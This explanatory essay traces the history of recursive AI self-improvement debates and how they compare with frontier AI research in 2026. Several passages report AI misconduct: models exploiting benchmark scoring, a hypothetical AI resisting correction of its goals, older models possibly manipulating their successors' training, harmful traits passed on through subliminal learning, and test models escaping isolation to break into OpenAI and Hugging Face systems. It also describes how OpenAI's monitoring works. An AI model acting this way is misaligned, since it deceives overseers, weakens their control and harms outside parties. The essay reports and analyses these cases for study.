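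More time or money would probably not have helped, since the agent spent less than half of its budget for running the model and stopped with hours to spare. It also had AI reviewers assess its drafts dozens of times, and they never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the same problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias, but think the papers were too poor for it to have changed the outcome. They repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Both models were several months behind the best available by December.

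### Whether judgement will remain the limit

Anthropic gives two replies to the objection that people still make the most important decisions. One is that AI would speed up research considerably even if its judgement never improved. Major new ideas, such as the transformer, are years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people need to do only a small fraction of the work, each person can direct far more of it.

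Amdahl's law supports this up to a point. If people do 5% of the work, the overall speed-up could be enormous, but it could not exceed 20-fold. The "compounding acceleration" that Anthropic describes could not continue for long unless people's share kept shrinking or they did their part faster too.

The other reply is that AI's judgement is also improving. Anthropic suggests that research taste may be like explaining jokes, which AI was once bad at and then learned to do. The rise from 51% to 64% on Anthropic's next-step test fits this view, and so does Epoch AI's trial, in which the best score rose from 65% to about 82% in a month. Both trends cover short periods and few tasks, and the agents in the shadow projects failed in ways that neither test measures well, such as sticking with a weak approach for days.

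AI has also shown that it can do highly original work. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). The proofs concern the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers in much the same way as the better-known determinant. They show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. Both proofs come with computer-checkable versions.

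These proofs show that AI can do more than recombine known methods on routine problems. But people had stated the VP ≠ VNP problem precisely decades earlier, and a program can check whether each step of a proof is valid. The agents in the shadow projects had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question, and they accepted too little.

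## A sudden jump by one program or a gradual rise across an industry

AI could take over the remaining human work in AI research gradually or within a short time. In either case, one company could pull far ahead, or the whole industry could advance together. Early debate often treated the speed of the change and whether one company pulls ahead as a single question, because in its most dramatic scenario a single program leaps ahead and nobody catches up.

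| | One project pulls far ahead | Many projects share the gains |
|---|---|---|
| Progress jumps | A program improves itself until it is more capable than the rest of the world | The whole economy switches to much faster growth |
| Progress is gradual | A company improves slightly faster than its rivals, and its lead compounds for years | Rivals improve steadily and borrow from one another |

In 2008, Yudkowsky expected a jump by one project. Hanson also expected a sudden change, but thought that its benefits would spread widely.

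### The 2008 debate

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It owns a set of tools that are good for improving one another and plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

The closest real example Hanson knew was the work of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart and his team. In the 1960s, the team tried to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. In 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools had not made it remarkably productive, even at making tools. Hanson concluded that a good tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

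Yudkowsky thought the comparison left out the most important difference. Engelbart's tools did not change their users' brains, whereas an AI that rewrote itself would improve the system making the improvements. He therefore thought economic history was a poor guide to how fast such an AI would progress.

Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", where a small team adds some discoveries of its own to published research and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. In a live debate with Hanson in 2011, he guessed that about ten major insights into intelligence were still missing. Hanson thought a mind's power came mostly from the huge amount it knows, and much less from its basic design. In his view, a new AI with a clever design would still know almost nothing and would have to catch up with everything people had learned.

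Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether AI systems could share what they learned. Yudkowsky argued that if two AIs each saw an apple for the first time, they would store what they learned in different forms, even if they ran the same code. He thought improvements would also be hard to pass on, and so would stay with the AI that made them. Hanson replied that most technologies start in many incompatible versions and then settle on a standard. He argued that developers who share a standard can use one another's improvements, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat them.

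Hanson's historical evidence came from three times when growth sped up sharply: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Humans displaced their nearest relatives almost completely. Farming spread about half by farmers taking over land and half by their neighbours copying them, and the first industrial regions needed trading partners. So the gains were shared more widely each time. Hanson accepted that growth could be fast, since the same pattern suggested to him that the economy might one day double in about a month. He mainly doubted that one small project could cause such growth and keep the benefits.

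Yudkowsky's timescale was more flexible than Hanson assumed when he summarised the scenario as a rise from insignificance to world domination in about a week. Yudkowsky answered that programmers might need years to bring an AI to the critical point, and that his argument would still hold if the rise after that took two years. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed such an AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could perhaps keep the AI secret for that long.

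Before the 2011 debate, the audience favoured Yudkowsky's side by 45 votes to 40. Afterwards it favoured Hanson's by 33 to 32, with more people undecided. Hanson thought the shift was weak evidence for his arguments, because people with contrarian views usually gain votes in such debates.

### Whose predictions did better

In 2023, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review on LessWrong, looked for predictions in the debate that later events could test.

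| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, Lenat's database of handwritten common sense, promising? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, programmed AI or computer copies of human brains? | Programmed AI | Copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Can different AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Can they easily share better algorithms? | No | Yes | Hanson |
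| Does AI need very powerful hardware? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Does AI need most of what people have already learned? | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Will progress come from a few big insights? | Yes | No, from many small ones | Unclear |

The review concludes that Hanson did slightly better overall, but commenters disputed several of its verdicts. One objected that it made Hanson's view sound too much like modern AI. Hanson had admired Cyc because he thought people would have to enter knowledge by hand, whereas modern networks learn from raw text.

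The most contested point was how easily advances in one AI system carry over to others. Nearly all leading models now use the transformer, so an improvement to it can help with text, images and speech. Developers can even merge some networks by averaging their weights. Critics replied that merging generally requires networks with a common starting point, and that companies mostly train new models without reusing the old ones' weights, as Yudkowsky would have expected. Both sides have a point, because published methods spread easily but what a network has learned is hard to transfer. Developers get around this by training one model on text written by another.

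The record on hardware favors Hanson more clearly. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind roughly as capable as a human's. The recent growth of AI dates from 2012, when researchers used graphics chips to train a much larger image-recognition network than they otherwise could have. The computing power used in leading projects then doubled about every six months until 2020. Even with today's algorithms, researchers in 2008 would have needed far more than a desktop computer to train a leading model, though one commenter suggested that those algorithms would have helped them more than today's chips.

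The evidence is mixed on whether AI systems need human knowledge to become highly capable. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without studying any human games, which Yudkowsky took as support for his view. Hanson considered it weak evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow programs could improve quickly. Language models, which are much more general, depend on vast amounts of human writing.

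Neither debater foresaw that training a large network on that writing would work so well. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical design. Yudkowsky said he was emphatically not using neural networks, and criticised people who hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence. Hanson was right that AI would need an enormous amount of content, though models learned it from existing text. Yudkowsky correctly expected that a system able to do one demanding job could learn many others, but developers built such systems with huge computing resources that no team in a basement could afford.

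### Crossover and the size of a lead

Bostrom's crossover is the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work. The concept helps connect the speed of progress with who benefits. An AI can contribute a great deal before reaching the crossover.

A sudden jump makes it more likely that one project will capture the gains. If the leading project went from human-level AI to something far more capable in a week, and its closest rival was six months behind, it would finish before the rival had started. If the rise took ten years, a six-month lead would matter much less.

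Fast growth can have a similar effect without a jump. Suppose two companies' systems improve at the same steady rate, with one company always six months behind. The leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower if ability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. With monthly doubling, the leader may be able to do things that the follower cannot defend against or imitate, even though the lag is still six months.

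A company's crossover is harder to identify than a self-editing program's. The model does not improve itself, so the comparison has to be between what people and agents contribute to the company's whole research operation. By August 2026, OpenAI had passed the crossover if contributions are measured in working hours, but probably not if they are measured in important ideas.

### Mediocre AI before excellent AI

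Hanson expected copies of human brains to come first, so his position seemed less relevant as machine learning advanced. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano then took up the case for gradual progress, revisiting some of Hanson's arguments in 2018 and adding new ones.

Christiano argued that it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still be very useful, so if many developers are competing, one of them will probably build and sell that version first. Likewise, someone will have an AI that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone has one that is excellent at it. The mediocre one will already have sped up research, so the excellent one will arrive in a world that is changing quickly.

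He called this a "slow takeoff", but he meant that AI would have large effects earlier, not that powerful AI would take longer to arrive. He also proposed an economic test, under which a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3%, closer to the recent rate, doubling takes about 23 years.

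The best counterexample Christiano could find was the difference between chimpanzees and humans, where a fairly small change in the brain led to an enormous change in what the species could do. He replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build machines. He argued that AI developers try to make every version useful, so they should get much more out of the intermediate stages.

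In September 2021, Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful AI would have a slightly worse predecessor, but denied that the predecessor would have a nearly proportional effect on the world. For example, no cryptocurrency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions a year earlier. He also argued that the human brain remained a problem for Christiano, whatever evolution had been selecting for, because it showed that a small change in design could produce a huge range of new abilities.

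Gradual improvement can lead to a sharp change in usefulness. Suppose an employer accepts work only if it meets all 20 requirements, and an AI's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others. If that chance is 82%, the employer accepts about 2% of the work. At 95% the employer accepts 36%, and at 99%, 82%. Similarly, in Epoch AI's trial of November 2026, meeting about 82% of the criteria was not enough to complete any task to an employee's standard. Christiano's side can answer that people already find such models useful because they can correct the mistakes themselves.

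Yudkowsky also argued that mediocre self-improvement might come only days before excellent self-improvement, just as a chain reaction dies out at a multiplication factor of 0.999 and keeps growing at 1.001. But the speed depends on how long each round takes, as it did in Fermi's reactor. At 1.001, doubling takes 693 rounds, which is less than 12 minutes if each round takes a second and 58 years if each takes a month. At the pace of today's training runs, an abrupt change would require a much larger multiplication factor or a faster way to improve.

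On the economic test, Yudkowsky predicted no four-year doubling of economic output before AI transformed or destroyed the world. He thought laws and slow institutions would prevent AI from having a large effect on the economy. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in an hour, but trials and approval cause most of the delay. He expected growth to stay close to normal until an AI became powerful enough to ignore the rules.

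*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* adds that the economy could change suddenly even if the technology improved steadily. If people's output stays at 100 while AI's output starts at 0.1 and grows tenfold each year, total output after one, two, three and four years is 101, 110, 200 and 1,100. Hardly anyone watching the economic figures would notice AI's growth for the first two years. The economy would complete its first four-year doubling only about five weeks before its first one-year doubling. Few people would experience this as slow, although it would narrowly pass Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

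The world economy had not come close to either kind of doubling by December 2026, so the test does not yet support either side. It also measures only indirectly whether AI is improving AI. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* separates improvements in models from their wider economic effects, which depend on how quickly people adopt AI and on other bottlenecks. A company's models could improve dramatically while most of the economy changed little.

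### Drexler's network of services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler questioned whether a single AI had to do the improving. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he described advanced AI as a growing collection of services. Each service performs a limited task, such as translating a document or testing a program, and AI can also help develop new services.

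AI research also consists of many tasks, and developers can automate them one at a time. As they do, research speeds up and produces better tools, which can automate more tasks. This improvement is recursive, but it occurs in the research process as a whole, so no service needs to understand or edit itself, or to have a long-term goal of becoming more intelligent.

This is close to how AI companies worked in 2026. Drexler's account was more accurate on this point than either side of the 2008 debate, although he was predicting less far ahead.

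However, he expected more specialisation than there has been. He pictured many different systems supplying the services, but in practice one general model can do most of the jobs, with copies that differ mainly in their instructions and tools. This favours concentration, because a company with a better general model can improve nearly all of its automated research at once, which a company with only a better program for testing code could not do.

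### Changes in the pace of progress

METR's "time horizon" is one of the most widely used measures of progress in AI agents. It estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers models from 2019 onwards, and its current version uses a larger set of tasks than the March 2025 original.

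METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months. It noted that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but it had only six data points for that period. *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026) reports that the 2026 update confirmed a faster trend. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives the doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158), based on METR's data as of October.

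If models can complete one-hour tasks and the length of task they can complete doubles every seven months, they would reach 11-hour tasks after two years. If it doubles every 129 days, they would reach 50-hour tasks. The second trend is faster growth, not a jump in ability. An AI that suddenly went from one-hour tasks to month-long ones would be far above either trend.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested for such changes more formally. It fitted several curves to past results, including a straight line and a curve that keeps getting steeper, and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: METR's time horizon, an index of general ability and an index of mathematical ability.

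Epoch AI links the acceleration in AI progress to reasoning models, which developers have trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. *METR time horizons now 10x year* expects the pace to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of computing costs. Developers could expand it very quickly while that share was small, but after that they can expand it only about as fast as their total computing power grows. If this explanation is right, much of the acceleration came from a method that people introduced, and it would have happened even if AI had not begun to improve itself.

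Reasoning models also offer some support for Yudkowsky's belief in big insights, since one change in training affected several measures at once. But they do not support his belief that an insight would stay with one project. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the following January DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model and described its method.

The time horizon has become a less reliable measure as its importance has grown. Metavert lists the best-measured result for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, after METR corrected an error that had put it at about 14.5. It also notes that METR had no usable figures for several newer models. Reviewers found that the model had exploited the scoring in at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. An abrupt gain in late 2026 might therefore not appear in the published trend.

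Other evidence from 2026 includes some sudden changes. Agents' working time at OpenAI rose steeply over the summer, but this was a change in how much people used agents, and a modest improvement in reliability could have caused it. The AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP are better evidence of a jump in ability. But a problem is either solved or unsolved, so even steady progress in mathematical ability would produce a sudden result.

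### Large companies with close rivals

The leading projects have thousands of staff and training costs of hundreds of millions of dollars. They are much larger than Yudkowsky's team in a basement but much more concentrated than Hanson's whole economy. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* describes two or perhaps three companies consolidating into an oligopoly, with access to the best models and the resources to build the next ones.

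No company in this small group has a large lead that outsiders can see. The best models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks in November 2026, and the two companies released their proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day. At the recent rate of progress, a rival four months behind would have a time horizon about half as long as the leader's.

Simultaneous releases are imperfect evidence of a close race, since a company can hold a result back until a competitor is about to publish. Public scores also exclude models that a company uses only internally. When progress is fast, a few months' delay before release could hide a considerable lead.

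During the 2008 debate, Hanson listed conditions that would increase or reduce the best competitor's lead, and several of them describe the current industry well. Information leaks and shared standards reduce a lead, and today most companies use similar networks, researchers change jobs, and anyone can study a public model's behaviour. Unequal resources and advantages that build on earlier success increase a lead. A company with more chips can run more agents and experiments, and it can use its revenue to buy still more chips.

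The first pair of conditions explains why the leaders stay close to one another, and the second may explain why few new companies join them. If AI took over more of the research, companies with many chips might pull further ahead. They might also find it easier to keep discoveries secret, because fewer people would need to know about them. Hanson's argument from leaks would then be weaker than when people did all the work.

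### Has gradual progress refuted the threshold?

Supporters of the gradual view think events have largely settled the question in their favor. AI now helps with research at many stages without setting off an explosion. As Christiano predicted, it began as a mediocre assistant, and companies found it worth using long before it could replace a researcher. Interconnects accepts that self-improvement is real and that AI is abruptly changing research jobs, but argues that self-improvement does not lead to a fast takeoff. Technologik accepts that AI already filters data, writes code and builds experiments, but suspects that many of the remaining barriers will be harder for better models to remove than people assume.

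Supporters of the threshold reply that they always placed it beyond the AI assistants built so far. In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected the "real FOOM" when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, though a rise that began earlier might bring it to that point. Favaro and Clark's definition of recursive self-improvement also requires full autonomy, which no system had reached by December 2026. On this view, the gradual arrival of AI assistants is weak evidence about what will happen when they no longer need people.

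Amdahl's law shows why the early stages are weak evidence about the later ones. If agents take almost no time over their share of the work, automating half of it doubles the pace of research, automating 90% makes it 10 times as fast, and automating 99% makes it 100 times as fast. Even if automation spread at a steady rate, most of the acceleration would come near the end. A shortage of chips might limit the acceleration well before then, but a record that covers only the early part cannot rule out a steep rise later.

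In his 2008 posts, Yudkowsky listed what he thought could and could not happen, so the threshold view can't be defended just by saying that the threshold is still ahead. He considered it possible, though unlikely, that programmers with only a partial understanding of intelligence would build an AI that improved fairly smoothly, perhaps all the way to average human ability. Its progress would come from its developers' work, and it might already use huge amounts of hardware, so adding more would not set off an intelligence explosion. This description fits large language models well, and he wrote that such an outcome would count against him to some degree.

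Yudkowsky's theory would be wrong if developers then pushed such an AI past the level of a very smart human and it kept improving smoothly without understanding its own workings. AI has arguably passed that level in mathematics, but it still fails at ordinary research tasks that a competent employee could do. These uneven abilities make the test hard to apply, because it assumes that an AI's overall level is clear enough to compare with a person's.

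A more practical test would track the pace of research inside a company as people's share of the work falls. If agents took over choosing problems and judging results, and progress sped up only a little, the case for a sharp threshold would be much weaker. If progress sped up far more than it had when agents took over coding, supporters of the threshold would have been right about the timing, even if many companies had reached that point together and no program had rewritten its own code.

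## Who shapes the next model

As agents take over more of the research, they gain influence over how the next model will behave. In seed AI theory, the makers would give the program its goals at the start, and the program would preserve them through every rewrite. Developers in 2026 train each new model separately, so they have a chance to correct its behaviour in every generation, but they rely on older models to help.

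### Why a program might protect its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with goals would usually try to keep them. Such a system judges every option by its current goals, including the option of changing them. Omohundro's example is a machine that loves books. If an arsonist altered it so that it enjoyed burning them, its future self would destroy the books it now wants to preserve, so the machine has a reason to prevent the alteration.

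The same applies to a harmless change. Suppose the machine can save 1,000 books a year, or accept a new goal and save 1,000 stamps instead. The present machine makes the choice by its current goal, and by that goal the change means 1,000 fewer books a year, even though the stamps would fully satisfy the later machine's goal.

By Omohundro's argument, a seed AI would try to keep its goals when it rewrote itself, even with nobody watching. This would be reassuring if its goals were good, but if they were slightly wrong, it might resist its makers' attempts to fix them. I. J. Good had made the benefits of his machine depend on its being docile enough to explain how to control it, but such a machine might have reasons not to.

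Omohundro described a tendency that designers could counteract, and he allowed for exceptions, such as a machine changing its goals to make a threat more credible to a rival. The argument also depends on the system having definite goals and being able to foresee how a change would affect them. A language model's tendencies are spread across billions of weights and can vary with the prompt, so the argument applies less well to it than to the planning machine Omohundro had in mind. It would apply better if developers trained models to pursue long-term aims more consistently.

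To keep early mistakes from becoming permanent, Yudkowsky had already proposed in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that the AI treat its first goals as an approximation of the right ones, and its programmers' later corrections as evidence about how to improve them. Such an AI would welcome corrections because they would help it do what it was trying to do. The programmers would still have to get this way of learning right at the start, because the AI would use it to interpret everything they told it later.

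### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

To preserve its goals, a program also needs some assurance that its successor will pursue them. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) for programs that act only after proving that an action serves their goal, much as the Gödel machine does. A design "tiles" if it can approve a successor of the same kind, which can approve another, like identical tiles across a floor.

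Imagine a program that operates a crane and lifts a load only after proving that the lift is safe. It wants to hand over to a faster program that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. It can't check all the future lifts in advance, because the successor is useful only if it can handle cases that the first program has not worked out. The first program therefore needs a general argument:

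1. The successor lifts a load only if it has proved that the lift is safe.
2. If the successor has proved that a lift is safe, then it is safe.
3. Every lift the successor makes will therefore be safe.

The program can confirm the first step by reading the successor's code. The second step is the obstacle. Because both programs use the same axioms, the first would have to prove that its own proofs are trustworthy. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed how little a formal system can prove about this. Write □*P* for "the system can prove *P*". Löb's theorem states that

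if the system proves (□*P* → *P*), then it proves *P*.

The program can therefore prove "if the successor proves that this lift is safe, then the lift is safe" only for lifts that it could prove safe itself. It cannot prove this for all lifts at once unless its axioms are inconsistent, which would make its proofs worthless.

A program can trust a successor that uses weaker axioms. Suppose the first program has an extra axiom stating that its successor's proofs are reliable. The successor lacks that axiom, so it can approve only an even weaker program. A chain that starts with 100 such axioms ends after 100 generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this limit but considered none of them a full solution.

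The result undermines the hope that a program could use this simple kind of proof to guarantee its goals through an unlimited series of rewrites. It does not rule out self-improvement. People trust their colleagues without a proof that they reason correctly, and the self-rewriting programs of recent years rely on tests. But tests cover only the situations that someone tries, and a successor may meet very different ones later.

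### What older models pass on

Today's developers train a model's successor and examine its behaviour, rather than asking the model to guarantee the successor's goals. They can then change the data or rewards and train it again, or abandon it. In seed AI theory, developers would have no such regular opportunity, because the program would be running and rewriting itself throughout.

The older models still affect the outcome, because they write training data, grade answers and review code. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, warns that models the company uses extensively could manipulate how it trains and deploys their successors, as well as the evidence it uses to judge whether those successors are safe.

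A model could also pass on a trait unintentionally. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which a teacher model produced training data for a student model. The researchers instructed a small version of GPT-4.1 to love owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers and trained a copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. This student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Lists from a teacher without the owl instruction had no comparable effect.

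Harmful tendencies also passed through numbers. Cloud, Le and colleagues trained a teacher model to behave badly, then removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to about 10% of a set of innocent questions, compared with none for the original model and less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

The effect depended on the two models' starting weights and generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. It also disappeared when the researchers put the numbers in the student's prompt instead of training the student on them. The lists apparently contained only small statistical traces of the teacher's weights, with no message that a reader could decode.

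The mathematics of training shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose that the teacher's weights equal the student's plus a small change Δ, such as the change that made it love owls. Let *J* be a table showing how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. To see whether this is also the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

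Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = ‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and usually moves the student some way towards it, whatever the data are about. If the student starts with different weights, its table *J* is different, and the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also covers only one small step, so experiments were needed to show that the effect could survive a full round of training.

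The experiments were artificial, since all the student's new data came from one teacher with a strong, simple trait. A developer that mixes data from many sources might see a much weaker effect. Even in the experiments, some traits did not pass from teacher to student in some models.

For successor models, the risk depends on how a company builds them. This route should mostly be closed if the company repeats pre-training from new random weights, but it may be open if the company trains a new version from the same base model. The final version of DeepSeek-R1 started from the same base model as the version that wrote the solutions it was trained on, while the smaller models started from other companies' networks. Checking the solutions for correctness would not have ruled out something harmful passing to the final version, though this doesn't mean that anything did.

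Older models can also pass on tendencies through the visible content of their data, and this can happen between any two models. For example, a grader that prefers flattering answers will reward flattery in its successor. People could notice this by reading the answers, but human review was already a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company plans to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for problems, including training data that conflict with its published principles for Claude. That should catch more than people could alone, but it also makes the older models responsible for part of the search. Anthropic recommends that once AI does much of the analysis behind safety decisions, developers account for the possibility that it has manipulated key evidence.

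### The threshold in company policies

Early theorists described a point after which AI would improve without human help. Leading companies have since included versions of this point in their safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities and the precautions each would require.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the closest to the older theory. It has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level when its effect, relative to how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, is like giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" when it can recursively improve itself, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. OpenAI requires stronger security for a model at the High level, and commits to halting further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

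Google DeepMind set out its own levels in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025. All three companies use two kinds of test, one for how much of the researchers' work AI can do and one for how much progress has accelerated.

| Company | AI does the researchers' work | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five) | AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and the automation of research is a plausible cause |
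| OpenAI (Critical) | An agent is a superhuman research scientist | A new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The use of AI makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past |

The companies' standards for speed differ greatly. Anthropic's doubling refers to AI progress as a whole. In the company's example, a normal year triples computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double speed would bring two years' worth of progress, an 81-fold gain. Under OpenAI's threshold, an advance like the one from its o1 model to o3 would have to take about four weeks.

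These definitions have changed as the companies learned more about what they were trying to measure. In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold into two levels, one for the ability to fully automate entry-level research and one for the ability to dramatically accelerate progress, according to the update history in Anthropic (2026). When the company rewrote the policy in February 2026, it described compressing two years of progress into one. Readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April the company clarified that it meant doubling the pace of progress itself. This standard is harder to meet because more productive researchers still have to share the same chips.

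OpenAI had treated self-improvement as part of "model autonomy", along with a model's other abilities, such as copying itself to other computers. In 2025 it made self-improvement a separate category because it saw a distinct risk of rapid acceleration that would be hard to track. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from April 2026, instead combines automated research with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Combining the two risks makes sense if automated researchers are the models with the best opportunity to influence their successors. The company also introduced "tracked capability levels" in some areas, including one for a model's ability to act stealthily and understand its own situation.

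Anthropic has also weakened the link between reaching a threshold and stopping. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to follow the stricter industry recommendations on its own. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. That could well happen, but any company could use the same argument to justify continuing. Some of Anthropic's commitments apply if it can be confident that its competitors are taking the same precautions, and it can still pause whenever it chooses.

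### Crossing a threshold slowly

A company could pass one of these thresholds without noticing. If the pace of progress rose by 10% every quarter, it would be only about 46% higher than a year earlier, but it would pass double its original level in the eighth quarter and five times that level in the seventeenth. Comparing each year with the one before would never reveal this, so it helps that OpenAI uses 2024 as a fixed baseline and Anthropic uses progress without significant help from AI.

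Even with a fixed baseline, it is hard to measure progress and identify its cause. AP reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in October as a year earlier. This does not establish that the company's second test has been met, because the test concerns gains in AI's overall abilities, and more chips or staff might account for part of the increase. It also becomes harder to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI the longer AI contributes to research.

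Tests based on replacing researchers have a different weakness, which is that AI could speed up research greatly before meeting them. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), "leading" meant that Claude could complete most of a given task from a general request, under human supervision. A company could go from 26% to 95% without meeting a test that requires AI to replace everyone. By Amdahl's law, its research might by then be up to 20 times as fast, so the warning would probably have to come from the test of speed.

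Anthropic had already found its lower threshold hard to apply. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level research, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy did not yet require one. The current version of the policy has no entry-level threshold, though Anthropic notes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

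An online critique, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that OpenAI's threshold would take effect too late. Seven months at five times the 2024 pace would bring nearly three years of progress before the company had to stop. The critique also objects that OpenAI has not defined a generation of improvement or "several months", and that no outside evaluator checked OpenAI's self-improvement assessment of GPT-5.5. OpenAI's other test, a superhuman research agent, could trigger a halt earlier. But the company would have to recognise such an agent, and the objection about outside evaluation applies to that judgement too.

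The critique proposes an independently measured limit: development would halt when models had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people two months. This limit would be clearer than OpenAI's definition. However, METR has struggled to measure tasks much shorter than that with its current methods, so the limit would first need a better test.

### OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026

OpenAI restricted its own training in July and August 2026, which is some evidence of whether people can still stop the process. It did so because of hacking ability, so the episode did not test whether the company could recognise dangerous self-improvement.

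The restrictions began after an accident during internal cybersecurity tests, in which OpenAI ran models with reduced safeguards to find out what they could do. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the models to attack Hugging Face.

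On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran code for its training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Some other work resumed sooner under the new controls. Most of the reinforcement learning on Astra-class models between 20 July and 6 August was to test safety and security improvements.

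On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its Astra model, which had not been involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development and pause internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that by 18 August much of this work was still paused and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold.

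The company used part of this time to expand its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. People make the final decision, but they depend on AI to alert them when one is needed. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

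OpenAI could therefore interrupt important training when it chose to, at considerable cost. It either had more trouble slowing research as a whole or did not try to. After the 7 August restrictions, researchers moved most of the computing power they could no longer use for Astra to other models. OpenAI's figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power for reinforcement learning, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

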